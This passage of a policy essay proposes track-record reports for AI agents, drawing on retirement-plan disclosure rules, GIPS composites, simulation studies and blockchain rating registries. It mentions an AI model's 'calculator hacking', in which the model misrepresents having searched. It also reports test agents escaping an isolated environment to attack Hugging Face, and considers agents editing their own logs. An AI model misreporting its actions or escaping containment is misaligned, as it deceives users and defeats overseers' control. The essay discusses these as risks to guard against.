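Restarting the record also lets a developer erase a bad year by releasing a trivial update. If the record carries over instead, a developer may be tempted to earn a good record with an expensive model and then switch to a cheaper one.

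Carrying a record over after a model update is more reasonable than it looks. Williams and colleagues compared two forecasts of how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave. One came from simulated use of the new model, and the other assumed that the previous model's rates would continue. The simulation was closer in only 11 of the 20 categories. But among the 11 categories where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it was closer in 8. Users therefore most need a new record when an update changes something important, because until then the old one is a good guide.

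The SEC's conditions for advertising results from a previous firm can help determine when an agent's old record is still relevant. Securities Law Group's *THE “MARKETING RULE* explains that the person "primarily responsible" for a record is whoever made the investment decisions. In an AI agent, the model makes most of the decisions, within limits set by its instructions and tools, so the developer should not present an old model's results as a new one's. The other conditions are easier to apply to agents. The old and new tasks should be similar, the record should include every version that did them, and the chart should disclose the change of model.

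Linking meets these conditions and keeps the old results useful. Before the switch, the developer gives both versions the same past requests and publishes both scores. This needs fewer cases than comparing separate trips, because both versions face identical tasks. Suppose the versions disagree on 30 of 1,000 requests, with only the new one failing on 25 and only the old one failing on 5. If they were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about once in 3,000 tests.

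The common test has to grow over time. GPT-5.1 showed a new behavior that OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. A test built only from older models' known failures would have had no category for it.

### Which changes count

The record should always mark a change of model or a change in how long the model is set to reason. Artificial Analysis reports that on one visual reasoning test, Gemini 4 Neon scored 33.4% at high effort, compared with 28.4% for Gemini 4 Carbon. At the next setting up, Neon scored 28.0%, slightly below Carbon.

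Prompts and tools can matter as much as the model. All five versions of Nubank's second agent used GPT-5.2, and the engineers changed only its instructions, its rules for using tools and how its parts fitted together. In simulation, the versions unnecessarily passed between 16% and 34% of conversations to a human. The second version of Nubank's first agent kept the previous version's model but added card selection and a safeguard against sending duplicate cards. It scored worst of the four versions that the researchers compared in real conversations.

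Permissions, meaning what an agent may do without asking, affect how much a mistake costs. If a developer raises an AI travel agent's limit for unapproved spending from $200 to $5,000, the agent may make no more mistakes, but each one could cost 25 times as much.

| Change | When to mark the record |
|---|---|
| Model or reasoning setting | Always |
| Tools | Whenever the agent gains or loses a kind of action |
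| Permissions | Whenever the agent can spend more or needs less approval |
| Prompt | When the common test shows a difference above a limit set in advance |

Developers edit prompts too often to mark every correction, so they need the test to decide which edits to mark. It should compare each new version with the last marked version, not the version just before it. Otherwise ten edits that each add 0.1 percentage points to the failure rate could all pass a limit of 0.5 points, and the failure rate would rise by a full point with no mark in the agent's record. The agent also needs a lasting identity, so that a developer cannot discard its history by renaming it.

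### Simulated results for new agents

Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest simulations as one source of figures, and they may be the only source for a new or newly updated agent. Until the agent has enough real trips, a chart could show these hypothetical results in a separate column headed "Simulated: no real users". The developer should state how many tasks it simulated, who or what played the user, and which tools were replaced with stand-ins. It should never add simulated trips to the count of real ones.

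The column's weight should depend on how well simulations predict real results. Two research groups checked this by having people play the customer in τ-bench, a role normally played by a language model.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people and 31 simulated users work through the same 165 airline and retail tasks with the same agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulated users. A developer that published the higher figure would have hidden about four in ten of the failures. The simulated users were more polite, gave more details at the start and complained less when the agent made a mistake. Four models trained to imitate users produced success rates lower than the one with people, but the researchers attribute this to the models' trouble following the task instructions.

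The automatic scoring was also unreliable. When τ-bench scored a conversation as a failure, people judged it successful 70.6% of the time. When it scored a conversation as a success, people judged it unsuccessful or only partly successful 33% of the time. A simulated column can therefore contain errors from misjudged success as well as from unrealistic user behavior.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9% depending only on which simulated user it was tested with. The researchers then tested the agent with people on 18 tasks, chosen so that its average success rate with simulated users was 50%. With US participants, the average was 45.2%. But the agent's success rate with people was 30.8% on tasks it had always failed in simulation, and only 39.0% on tasks where its simulated rate was 60%. These errors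 partly cancelled out in the average. Some of the gap may be due to chance, since the researchers sorted the tasks by the results of only five simulated runs.

The simulation was also less accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English than for speakers of Standard American English, so a single simulated figure would have been most misleading for the people the agent served worst. The agent succeeded 39.4% of the time with the first group and 50.6% of the time with the second. Among people aged 55 and over, the success rates were 33.4% and 52.1% respectively.

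Simulations may still be good enough to rank versions of the same agent. At Nubank, Alcobaça and colleagues compared 250 simulated conversations with 1,000 real ones for each of four versions. The simulation identified the best and worst versions but swapped the two in the middle. The correlation between simulated and real scores was 0.74, which could easily arise by chance with only four versions. A simpler simulator ranked the best version last. The researchers use simulation to choose which versions to test with real customers, and they base the final decision on that test.

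To forecast how a new model would behave, Williams and colleagues at OpenAI took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the last answer and had the new model write another. When the rate of a misbehaviour later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, this method had predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. Its worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, where it predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and the rate in real use was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The researchers attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the test setup and the real product, which they consider fixable.

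The method is harder to apply to agents, because an agent's next step depends on what its tools return, and an unreleased agent cannot be allowed to buy real tickets. For coding agents, Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools. They gave it the original conversation, the relevant code and records of past tool responses. A model asked to pick out the real run then chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to chance. Without those materials, it chose the simulated run 11.6% of the time. A travel developer could try the same with saved fares and timetables, though nobody has shown that this would predict missed flights.

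On this evidence, simulation is better for judging whether an update is likely to help than for estimating how often an agent will fail. A developer using simulation should publish the old version's simulated and real failure rates next to the new version's simulated rate, so readers can see how far off the last simulation was. Zhou and colleagues also recommend repeating a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with real people. For an AI travel agent, a trial with a few hundred users would reveal common problems within weeks, though probably not the rarest ones.

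## Agents fitted to one person

A travel agent that thousands of people share can build a useful record in about a year. A proxy agent works for one person and should take the risks she would take, so its record grows only as fast as she travels.

### Why a proxy's outcomes are hard to read

Suppose a woman takes ten trips a year, and her proxy has booked 40 trips without a missed flight. After n independent trials with no failures, the highest plausible failure rate, at 95% confidence, is roughly 3/n. Here that is:

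3/40 = 7.5%

An agent that misses 7.5% of flights has about a 4% chance of missing none in 40 trips. The invented assistants in the travel chart missed between 0.5% and 4%, so she could not tell from four years without a missed flight which of them her proxy resembles. She would need 150 trips without a miss, or fifteen years of travel, to lower the upper limit on its miss rate from 7.5% to 2%.

Her agent will not stay the same for that long. The developer will update it, as with any agent, but a proxy also changes whenever it learns something about its user. If she almost missed a flight in the first year, it may now book earlier taxis for that reason. She changes too, and may travel more cautiously once she has a baby.

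Her results are also hard to compare with anyone else's. Suppose Pat likes to reach the airport three hours early and Matt allows one hour. Proxies that fit them perfectly might miss 0.5% of Pat's flights and 4% of Matt's. If four-fifths of a developer's users are like Pat and the rest are like Matt, its proxies will miss 1.2% of flights. A rival with identical software and the opposite mix of users will report 3.3%.

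When Matt misses a flight, his proxy may have done what he wanted, since he accepts that risk in exchange for less waiting. A proxy that always got him there three hours early would have a better record but would waste two hours on every trip. If developers competed on missed flights, they would have a reason to make every proxy cautious, which would leave little point in fitting one to each person.

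### The case for proxies

A well-fitted proxy can look worse than an off-the-shelf agent in every column of a chart and still serve its user better. Suppose that missing a flight would cost a traveller $600 on half of her trips and $3,000 on the other half. Of the three assistants in the travel chart, the moderate one suits her best, at an average of $96 a trip before fees. A proxy that reads her calendar could act like the risk-neutral assistant on the first kind of trip and like the cautious one on the second:

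(61.50 + 105.00) / 2 = $83.25

She saves $12.75 a trip. But her proxy misses 2.25% of flights, compared with 2% for the moderate assistant, and she spends slightly longer at airports. An off-the-shelf assistant could do equally well if she told it before each trip how much was at stake, but many users would not bother.

Clatterbuck and colleagues also expect people to trust an agent more when it shares their attitude to risk. A cautious user may not trust an agent that takes big risks, and a bolder user may get frustrated with one that avoids them. A menu of three or four risk profiles will fit many people only roughly.

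They suggest that fitting agents more closely to their users could also shift legal responsibility. If an agent copies its user very accurately, courts may come to treat its actions as the user's own. A developer that wanted to rely on this argument should have to show how accurately the agent copied its user, and a count of missed flights does not measure that.

### Model portfolios and the retirement rule

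Retirement plans faced a similar problem when the disclosure rule took effect. Many offered model portfolios, which are ready-made ways to divide a member's money among the plan's funds. Alliance Benefit Group, a network of retirement-plan consultants and administrators, complained that the rule seemed to require past returns, expenses, benchmarks and a specific web address for every model portfolio. It said this would be onerous, and unfeasible for some portfolios, according to PLANSPONSOR's *ABG Wants Clarity for Advisers about Participant Fee Disclosure*. The group said conservative, moderate and aggressive models were extremely difficult to benchmark because they often blend several mutual funds.

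The complaint about benchmarks is the weaker part of this argument. An adviser who knows the proportions of a blend can create a benchmark by mixing indexes in the same proportions, as with the invented 2050 fund.

The Department of Labor's *Field Assistance Bulletin No. 2012-02R* (2012) largely gave the advisers what they wanted. A model portfolio does not ordinarily count as a plan investment option if the plan clearly presents it as only a way to divide money among the plan's options. It usually does count if the member buys a share in a separate fund that holds the mixture, or if the plan offers only model portfolios made of investments it does not list separately. The Department noted that some plans could already calculate the figures and allowed them to include model portfolios in the chart.

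The bulletin's example is a set of three portfolios labelled "conservative", "moderate" and "growth", which closely resembles the menu that Clatterbuck and colleagues want for AI agents. The rule on which they based their proposal therefore does not usually require a track record for the products most like the ones they propose.

### Managed accounts

The bulletin also exempts managed accounts, the closest thing in a retirement plan to a proxy agent. In a managed account, a professional firm invests one member's savings to suit her age, risk tolerance and other circumstances. The plan must name the firm, explain its fees and tell the member each quarter the dollar amount of fees charged to her account. The plan does not have to tell her how the firm's accounts have performed.

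In 2014 GAO studied eight providers with an estimated 95% of the managed-account business in plans of this kind. Their yearly fees ranged from $8 to $100 on a $10,000 account and from $20 to $5,000 on a $500,000 account. The $20 was a flat fee that one provider charged everyone.

Members had little evidence on whether the service was worth the fee. One provider told GAO that its clients earned about 1.82 percentage points a year more, after fees, than members without managed accounts. Figures from the fund company Vanguard, which GAO also examined, were less flattering:

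| Yearly return | Managed account | Self-directed | One target-date fund | One balanced fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of members earned this or less, 2006–2011 | −0.1% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 2.7% |
| A quarter of members earned this or more, 2007–2012 | 2.4% | 3.3% | 2.3% | 3.5% |

These figures cover only Vanguard's customers, and both periods include the 2008 crash, when balanced funds benefited from holding more bonds. A low return in a managed account is also ambiguous, like Matt's missed flights. It could mean that the firm invested badly or that the client wanted less risk.

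Several providers said that personal accounts were too varied for performance figures. One saw no way to measure performance because it built 20 to 50 portfolios for each plan. But another built 101 portfolios for each plan and reported returns. A provider that favoured disclosure said that firms could collect results from the plans' record keepers and combine them. One online report compared each account with a blend of indexes that matched the client's risk level. For a "growth" portfolio, the blend was 80% US stocks and 20% US bonds.

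Steve Anderson, the head of Schwab's retirement-plan business, replied to GAO, "It's tough to come up with a benchmark that is specific to you", according to InvestmentNews' *Managed accounts emerging on the 401(k) scene for plan sponsors*. He said the right mix of investments for each person mattered, not performance. If so, a provider should be able to show that its clients got the right mix. GAO found that providers instead gave employers figures such as changes in savings rates and diversification. Only one of the ten employers it interviewed had considered past returns when choosing a provider.

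GAO recommended that the Department of Labor require standard performance and benchmark figures for both members and employers. The Department agreed to consider this, at first as part of a project on brokerage windows, but it dropped that project from its active agenda in 2017. In 2025 it decided that the responses to two public requests for information were not enough to act on. GAO still listed both recommendations as open in April 2026, almost twelve years after making them.

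The Department's March 2026 proposal on choosing plan investments defined investment options more broadly, counting a managed account as one when it is the plan's default, according to Ascensus' *DOL Proposes New Guidance on Evaluating Designated Investment Alternatives in 401(k) Plans*. Under that approach, the fiduciary would consider the service's performance before choosing it, but the disclosure rule still would not require the plan to show it to members.

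Personalised products are getting cheaper. Philip Chao, who sells one, says managed accounts typically cost 0.6% to more than 1% a year on top of the funds' own expenses, while his product costs 0.29% in all (InvestmentNews' *Advisor says retirement plan defaults still target an average* (2026)). It adjusts each member's portfolio every quarter using her age, wages, balance and contributions. This fits the portfolio to what she can afford to lose, but doesn't take her attitude to risk into account.

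### Composites by risk class

Firms that manage separate accounts for many clients can already report on them together under the Global Investment Performance Standards (GIPS), voluntary rules from CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals. Under the current edition, *2020 GIPS Standards for Firms* (June 2019), a firm groups accounts with similar mandates into a composite and reports their combined record.

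Several GIPS rules make it harder for a firm to exaggerate its performance. According to K&L Gates, a firm must put every fee-paying account over which it has discretion into a composite, so it cannot leave out the clients who lost money. It must also disclose when the composite's record begins and when the firm created the composite. ACA Global's *2020 GIPS Standards Explanation of Provisions for Firms* points out that a composite created long after its record begins may have been put together with hindsight.

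The firm must also report internal dispersion, a measure of how much the accounts' returns differed in each year. It can omit this figure if the composite held five or fewer accounts for the full year (CFA Institute's *GIPS Asset Owners Report Comparison* (2021)). Two composites can both return 6% even though one firm's clients all earned between 5% and 7% and the other's earned anything from −10% to 20%.

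A developer of proxy agents could sort its users into risk classes, from very cautious to very bold, and publish a composite for each class. It should give each user equal weight, whereas GIPS composites give larger accounts more weight (CFA Institute's *GIPS Standards Handbook for Firms* (2020)). Suppose a $900,000 account gains 8% and two $50,000 accounts each lose 2%. The composite gains 7%, although two of the three clients lost money. Giving each trip equal weight would cause a similar problem, because someone who flew every week would outweigh several people who flew only on holiday.

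Dispersion also needs careful handling, because chance alone makes users' records differ. Suppose everyone in a class takes ten trips a year and every proxy has a true miss rate of 2%. About 82% of users will miss no flights, and about 17% will miss exactly one, which gives them a recorded rate of 10%. The standard deviation across users will be about:

√(0.02 × 0.98 / 10) = 4.4 percentage points

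If the developer finds a standard deviation of 6 points, the part that chance does not explain is √(6² − 4.4²), or about 4 points. The report should give this adjusted figure next to the raw one. Otherwise the agents in a class of infrequent travellers will seem to differ widely in performance.

Even the adjusted spread may arise because some users fly from less reliable airports, accept more risk than others in their class, or have badly fitted agents. A composite cannot separate these causes, which is its main weakness as a record of proxies. A developer could also improve its "cautious" record by moving users who miss flights into the "bold" class, so it should assign each user's class before the reporting period begins and leave it unchanged until the period ends.

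### Pooled estimates

A composite describes a class of users, but each user also wants to know about her own agent. Suppose the proxies in her class have missed 4 flights in 200 trips, or 2%, and hers has missed 2 in 40, or 5%. Pooling the two records gives:

(4 + 2) / (200 + 40) = 2.5%

The estimate stays close to the class's rate because her own record is weak evidence. If her agent's true miss rate were 2%, it would still have about a 19% chance of missing at least twice in 40 trips.

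Simply adding the records has a strange consequence for large classes. With 400 misses in 20,000 trips, the class's rate is still 2%, but the pooled estimate falls to 2.01% and her own experience barely counts. A bigger class gives a more precise average, but it does not make her any more like the people in it. The weight of the class's record should depend on how much its members differ:

estimate = (m × r + x) / (m + n)

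- r is the class's miss rate.
- x is the number of flights she has missed.
- n is the number of trips she has taken.
- m is the weight of the class's record, expressed as a number of trips.

In a common statistical model, m is r(1 − r)/s² − 1, where s is the standard deviation of users' true rates. If s is 1 percentage point, m is 195, so the 200 trips in the first calculation had about the right weight. If s is 4 points, as in the composite example, m is about 11 and her estimate rises to 4.3%.

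Pooling works worst for unusual users, who have the most to gain from a proxy. It pulls their estimates toward the results of people unlike them. It also makes a badly fitted agent look better than it is until that agent has failed several times. The user should therefore see her own count of trips and misses beside the pooled rate.

### Fidelity scores

Composites and pooled estimates count outcomes, so neither can show whether Matt's missed flight was a mistake. Fidelity is how closely a proxy's decisions match those its user would make or endorse. Every decision provides some evidence of fidelity, so the developer can assess it without waiting for rare failures.

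The developer could measure this by occasionally asking the user to choose between two options before she sees which one her agent prefers. Asking her to approve the agent's choice would take less effort, but people often accept a reasonable suggestion that they would not have made themselves.

The score also needs a benchmark, because many decisions are easy and most people would make them the same way. A good one is an agent that treats the user as average and ignores everything personal about her. Suppose that agent matches 80% of her choices and her proxy matches 85%. People are not fully consistent, so suppose too that she makes the same choice 90% of the time when she sees a question again a few weeks later. The proxy has made half of the possible improvement:

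(85 − 80) / (90 − 80) = 50%

The developer could truthfully advertise that its proxy is 94% as consistent with the user as she is with herself (85/90). But the average-user agent would score 89% on that measure without any fitting.

One user's answers are rarely enough to establish a difference of this size. If the two agents disagree on 15 of 100 choices and the proxy is right on 10 of those, it scores 5 points higher. If the agents were equally good, the proxy would still lead by at least that much about 15% of the time. The developer would have to combine scores from many users, and could then publish the average and spread for each risk class.

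A proxy can also follow its instructions perfectly when the instructions are wrong. Kurz, Magg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent AI as a Nested Principal-Agent Problem in Private Wealth Management*, simulated eight decisions from four invented mandates, in which a client instructs a wealth manager, who in turn instructs an AI system. The system acted on what the manager told it. When the manager left out the client's liabilities, the system made two choices that left the client short of cash. When the manager passed on the wrong balance between the client's interests and its own, four choices changed.

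Kurz and colleagues avoid this trap by scoring decisions against the client's original mandate, and they score outcomes separately. In the simulation, services that had met their forecasts when the system chose them left clients worse off than a reference service once the researchers applied actual 2022 exchange rates and bond yields. The cases are artificial, but real clients could easily have the same experience, and they would get no warning from a fidelity score alone.

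Small and large decisions also count equally in a fidelity score unless the developer weights them. For example, an agent scores 99% if it matches its user on 99 restaurant bookings and then puts her pension into a fund she would have refused.

### How well tests measure a person's risk attitude

A fidelity score only works if the user has a settled attitude for the agent to match. Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish what people say they prefer, what their behaviour suggests they prefer, and what would best serve their deeper values. If a man calls himself careful, regularly runs for his flights and wishes he allowed more time, no agent could be faithful to all three.

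Economists often measure risk attitudes with lotteries. In a test by Holt and Laury, people choose between a safer lottery that pays $2.00 or $1.60 and a riskier one that pays $3.85 or $0.10. They make the choice ten times, as the chance of the higher prize rises from 10% to 100%. At 40%, the safer lottery pays 16 cents more on average, and at 50%, the riskier one pays about 18 cents more. A risk-neutral person therefore picks the safer lottery four times and then switches, while a cautious person switches later.

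Holt and Laury found that people were more cautious with gambles when they would actually receive the winnings, and that raising the stakes made them more cautious only when the money was real. If a developer fits an agent to someone using a quiz about imaginary money, the agent will probably take too much risk for that person, especially in large decisions.

Different tests of risk attitude also give different results. In a 2014 review, Holt and Laury found little evidence that a person's risk attitude in one decision task matched her attitude in another, and different methods even ranked the same people in a different order. One test might therefore class a user as cautious and another as bold, which would change the composite her results count toward.

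Simple questions about a person's general habits do better. Thomas Dohmen and colleagues asked about 22,000 Germans to rate their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10. The answers were fairly reliable and helped predict choices in experiments with real money. But people's ratings differed between areas such as driving, health and finance. The correlations were about 0.5, so someone's attitude in one area explains only about a quarter of the variation in another. A single underlying trait accounted for about 60% of the variation overall.

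From this evidence, Clatterbuck and colleagues conclude that developers should start with broad risk classes instead of trying to calculate a precise risk attitude for each person. They illustrate the idea with how early an agent might get its user to the airport for an international flight:

| Willingness to take risks | Class | Arrival before the flight |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Extreme risk aversion | 6 hours |
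| 2–3 | Additional risk aversion | 4 hours |
| 4–6 | Default | 3 hours |
| 7–8 | Additional risk love | 2 hours |
| 9–10 | Extreme risk love | 1 hour |

The agent could then learn from the user's behaviour, but only within one area, so that her habits at airports would not affect how it invested her savings. Clatterbuck and colleagues predict that matching people to preset classes may work better than learning alone, but they have not tested this. Preset classes would also make reporting easier, because the developer could use them for its composites.

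### How well AI models predict individuals

In a 2024 report, Clatterbuck and colleagues expected learning methods to improve quickly. Since then, researchers have built many "digital twins", language models that answer questions as a particular person would. Their results depend heavily on the benchmark.

In an early study that looked promising, *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model. The model predicted each person's answers to a social survey 85% as accurately as people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. Given only demographic facts, such as age and sex, it scored 71%. The interviews therefore closed about half of the gap between the demographic score and 100% (14 of 29 percentage points).

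Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) collected answers to more than 500 questions from 2,058 people for *Twin-2K-500*. Their digital twins were about 72% accurate, while people who answered the same questions again were about 82% consistent with their first answers.

A larger test by many of the same researchers was less encouraging. *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities for Further Improvement* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) compared twins with the people they represented in 19 studies. The twins were 75% accurate, but models given only demographic information were just as accurate. The correlation between the twins' answers and the people's was only about 0.2, so the twins explained around 4% of the differences between people, although detailed personal information did improve that correlation. A developer that published only the 75% figure would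 hide how little of that accuracy came from detailed information about the individual.

The twins were also more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. A developer should report fidelity separately for different groups of users, since a good average could hide poor results for some of them.

Models seem to predict a person's choices better when they are given that person's earlier choices in the same task. Binz, Akata and colleagues trained a model called Centaur on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments (*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, 2025). In almost every experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of people who were not in its training data better than existing psychological models did. This fits the advice to learn within one area at a time. An agent that has data on 40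 of a person's flight bookings may predict her next booking well but her investment choices poorly.

These studies used models from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may do better. None of the studies followed an agent that made real decisions for one person over several years, which is the evidence a buyer would most like to see. Even a perfect model could not match a person's responses much more closely than she would match them herself if asked again.

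### What users give up

Fitting an agent to one person requires personal information, a point Scripps News makes in its headline, *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (2026). In finance, withholding information can mean going without the service. EU rules bar an adviser from recommending investments if necessary information about the client is missing, as Kurz and colleagues explain. Swiss rules require the provider to warn the client that it cannot judge whether the service suits her.

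Another drawback of a report is that the developer has to use those records for a second purpose. A travel record shows where someone was and when. A risk score can reveal more than the user expects, since Dohmen and colleagues found links between people's willingness to take risks and their smoking, traffic offences and choice of occupation. An insurer or lender might pay for a list of users in the "extreme risk love" class.

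Publishing only totals helps, but small changes in the totals can still expose one person. Suppose a developer reports that 50 users in a class took 500 trips and missed 12 flights. It then adds one late record and corrects the figures to 51 users, 512 trips and 14 missed flights. Anyone who knows whose record was late can work out that this person took 12 trips and missed 2 flights.

A developer could reduce this danger by setting a minimum class size, publishing only once a year and slightly altering the totals at random. Random changes of a few trips would hardly affect a class with 20,000 trips, but could make the figures for a class with 100 unreliable. The most unusual users would then have either less privacy or a vaguer record. Merging small classes would protect them better, but would compare them with people less like themselves.

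The developer can produce pooled estimates without collecting users' itineraries. Each user's device could send only her risk class and her counts of trips and missed flights. The developer would send back the class's rate and spread, and the device would calculate her estimate. Her fidelity score could also stay on the device, unless she agreed to contribute it to the class average. But if only satisfied users agreed, the published average would be too high. An outside checker also could not reconstruct the figures, because the itineraries would never leave users' devices.

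## Who would collect, check and require the reports

The figures in a track-record report would come from the developer's own logs, and the developer benefits if they look good. The SEC has already penalised investment advisers for misleading performance claims, and developers of AI agents might make them too. Readers therefore need to know who handled each figure between the agent's action and publication, and who could have changed it.

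### From the agent's action to the chart

Suppose an AI travel agent books a connection that is too short and the traveller misses her second flight. Before that failure can appear in a chart, someone has to log the request, confirm what happened, calculate the failure rate, audit the calculation and publish the result.

| Step | Who could falsify it | What would make this harder |
|---|---|---|
| Log the request | The developer, by leaving requests out, or the agent, if it can edit the log | A copy outside the developer's control |
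| Confirm the outcome | The developer, by marking a failure as a success, or a user who wants a refund | The airline's record of who boarded |
| Calculate the rate | The developer, by changing a definition or dropping a version | Fixed definitions and an outsider who repeats the calculation |
| Audit the figures | An auditor who wants to keep the developer as a client | An auditor the developer does not choose |
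| Publish the chart | An app store that favours its own agents | Public data that anyone can sort again |

The log needs the most protection, because every later step depends on it. Suppose an agent handles 10,000 trips and misses 200 flights, a rate of 2%. If the developer deletes the records of 100 failures, the rate falls to 100/9,900, or about 1%. An auditor who checks only the remaining entries won't detect the deletion, because those entries are all accurate.

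To find the missing trips, the auditor has to start from somebody else's records, such as card payments or airline bookings. The deleted trips are 1% of the total, so a random sample of 500 bookings from those records would include at least one of them with a probability of:

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ = 99.3%

A developer could also send an outside body a digital fingerprint of each day's log, a short code calculated from the contents. The code does not reveal the contents, but any later change to the log would produce a different code. This would keep a developer from secretly altering the log after a bad month, but it would not expose requests that the developer never logged.

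The agent should not be able to edit its own log either. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, describes a July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI reported that agents it was testing had escaped an environment meant to be isolated and carried out the attack. An ordinary AI travel agent is unlikely to do anything similar, but keeping the log out of its reach is an easy precaution.

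Some outcomes can't be confirmed by a neutral party. An airline can confirm that a passenger boarded, but only she can say whether she got the trip she wanted. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive one than she expected. She may call this a failure, and the developer may reply that she set no price limit. The report needs a rule for handling such disputes and should state how many there were.

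### Who would have the administrator's role

A retirement plan has an administrator who must give members the chart, and fiduciaries who must act in the members' interest. Consumers who choose an AI agent usually have neither. *Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026), a project for Stanford's Loyal Agents Initiative, surveyed the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April 2026. None of the four providers expressly accepted duties of loyalty or care, and all left users with much of the risk of relying on the output.

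Greenwood argues that companies building agents on these models could accept limited duties by contract. Many suppliers of legal software already do, because a law firm may lose the confidentiality of its clients' documents if it shares them with a company that is not acting as its legal agent. However, a developer would still be reporting on itself even if it accepted a duty to its users.

An app store could more easily make developers use one format, since it can refuse to list agents from developers that don't. It also has data on refunds and complaints. However, the companies that run app stores may sell their own agents. *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* (Goodman, 2026) warns that agents could let online platforms control what people do, as recommendation algorithms let them control what people see. A platform that also ranked the agents would have even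 more influence over what people do.

At work, the employer is the obvious candidate because it already chooses which tools its staff may use. But its interests differ from theirs. An AI travel agent that always books the cheapest connection saves the employer money but makes employees spend extra hours in airports.

A regulator has no agent to sell, but it would need legal authority and enough staff to check the figures. It would probably work best to divide the role, as the retirement rule does. Developers would supply the figures, as fund companies do now. Whoever offers users a choice of agents, such as an app store or an employer, would have a legal duty to show them all fairly. The regulator would set the format and the standards for auditors.

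### An open system of ratings

Users and other agents could instead rate an agent directly, with no administrator. ERC-8004, a standard for registering AI agents on public blockchains, provides a large real-world test of this approach. A public blockchain is a shared database that many computers maintain and no single company controls. The first ERC-8004 registries opened on the Ethereum blockchain on January 29, 2026.

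An owner adds an agent to the identity registry, usually with a link to a file that describes the agent's services. Anyone except the agent's owner or authorised operators can then submit a rating to the reputation registry. The standard also includes a validation registry for independent checks of an agent's work, but nobody had launched one on the main networks by mid-May.

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration and rating on three blockchains up to May 13, 2026.

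| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and at least one listed service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Ratings with no evidence of an interaction | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Median cost of moving an agent's average past 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

A rating counts as having evidence if its file includes proof of payment or identifies a task or tool. The standard makes this evidence optional. Some reviewers might have used an agent without attaching proof, so Xiong and colleagues also checked payment histories on Base. Only 6.2% of reviewers there had ever sent the type of payment that agents on the network usually accept.

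Moving a rating is cheap because a new account costs almost nothing. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, the number of perfect scores needed to raise its average to a target τ is:

k = n(τ − m) / (100 − τ), rounded up

An agent with ten ratings averaging 70 would need 20 perfect scores to reach 90. At the median cost of a rating, those scores would cost about 5 cents on Base and $1.10 on Ethereum. For the median agent in the study, one perfect score was enough. The median agent on Base had received $0.70 in payments, about 259 times the cost of that one score, though both sums are tiny.

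The formula assumes that no score can exceed 100, but the registry has no such limit. The agent with the most ratings had 1,552, averaging 99.9, and a single score of about −155,000 would bring that average down to zero. Under the label "review", some reviewers apparently scored agents out of 5 and others out of 100. Another 730 entries on Base were amounts of revenue, which can't be meaningfully averaged with scores on either scale.

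Xiong and colleagues looked for coordinated reviewers by tracing which account had first sent money to each reviewer's account. They flagged 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base. Different people may control accounts that were funded from the same source, so these shares may be too high. Removing the flagged reviewers would leave 86.8% of the rated agents on Base with no ratings.

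The study recommends a median or trimmed average, limits on each reviewer's influence, and ratings that refer to a verifiable payment or task. But a payment to the agent is weak evidence if the developer owns the agent, because the developer can hire it through a second account and get the fee back. Payments to an airline or hotel are better evidence because the developer cannot recover them so easily.

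The registries have kept growing despite these problems. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports more than 550,000 registered agent identities by October 2026. It proposes limiting the damage from false ratings instead of trying to detect them. Each participant states how much money it would trust another with, and a payment can go through only along a chain of these trust links. If honest participants trust a group of cheats with $20 in total, they can have at most $20 at risk with that group at any time, even if its members create 10,000 false accounts and praise one another. The limit held in tests with simulated attackers. It is useful for containing losses, but a traveller can't use it to find out which agent misses fewer flights.

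### Starting again under a new name

Even honest ratings have little effect on an agent's owner if the owner can abandon a bad record. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that can, at each point, either work honestly or cheat once, take what it can and start again with a damaged reputation or a new identity. The model treats reputation as an asset that brings in future business, and distinguishes how good the record is from how much evidence supports it.

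In simplified form, cheating pays when:

gain from cheating > future income lost + cost of starting again + any penalty

Suppose a developer earns $20,000 a month because its agent has a good reputation. If it cheats and relaunches the agent under a new identity, it will earn half as much for six months, a loss of $60,000, and spend $1,000 on the new identity. If it can keep $100,000 of its customers' money, it gains $39,000 overall. If it also had to forfeit a $50,000 deposit for cheating, it would lose $11,000 overall.

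A better reputation does not always make cheating less attractive. It gives the owner more to lose, but customers also entrust a well-regarded agent with larger sums, so there is more to steal. Deposits help, but they also tie up honest developers' money. Gatta and colleagues note that this can affect how much effort an honest agent puts into its work.

A company registered under its legal name cannot escape its record as easily as an anonymous account can. The register would also have to name the company's owners, who could otherwise dissolve it and form another. Naming owners matters more for the many small developers than for a large one such as Google, which could not escape a bad year by renaming itself.

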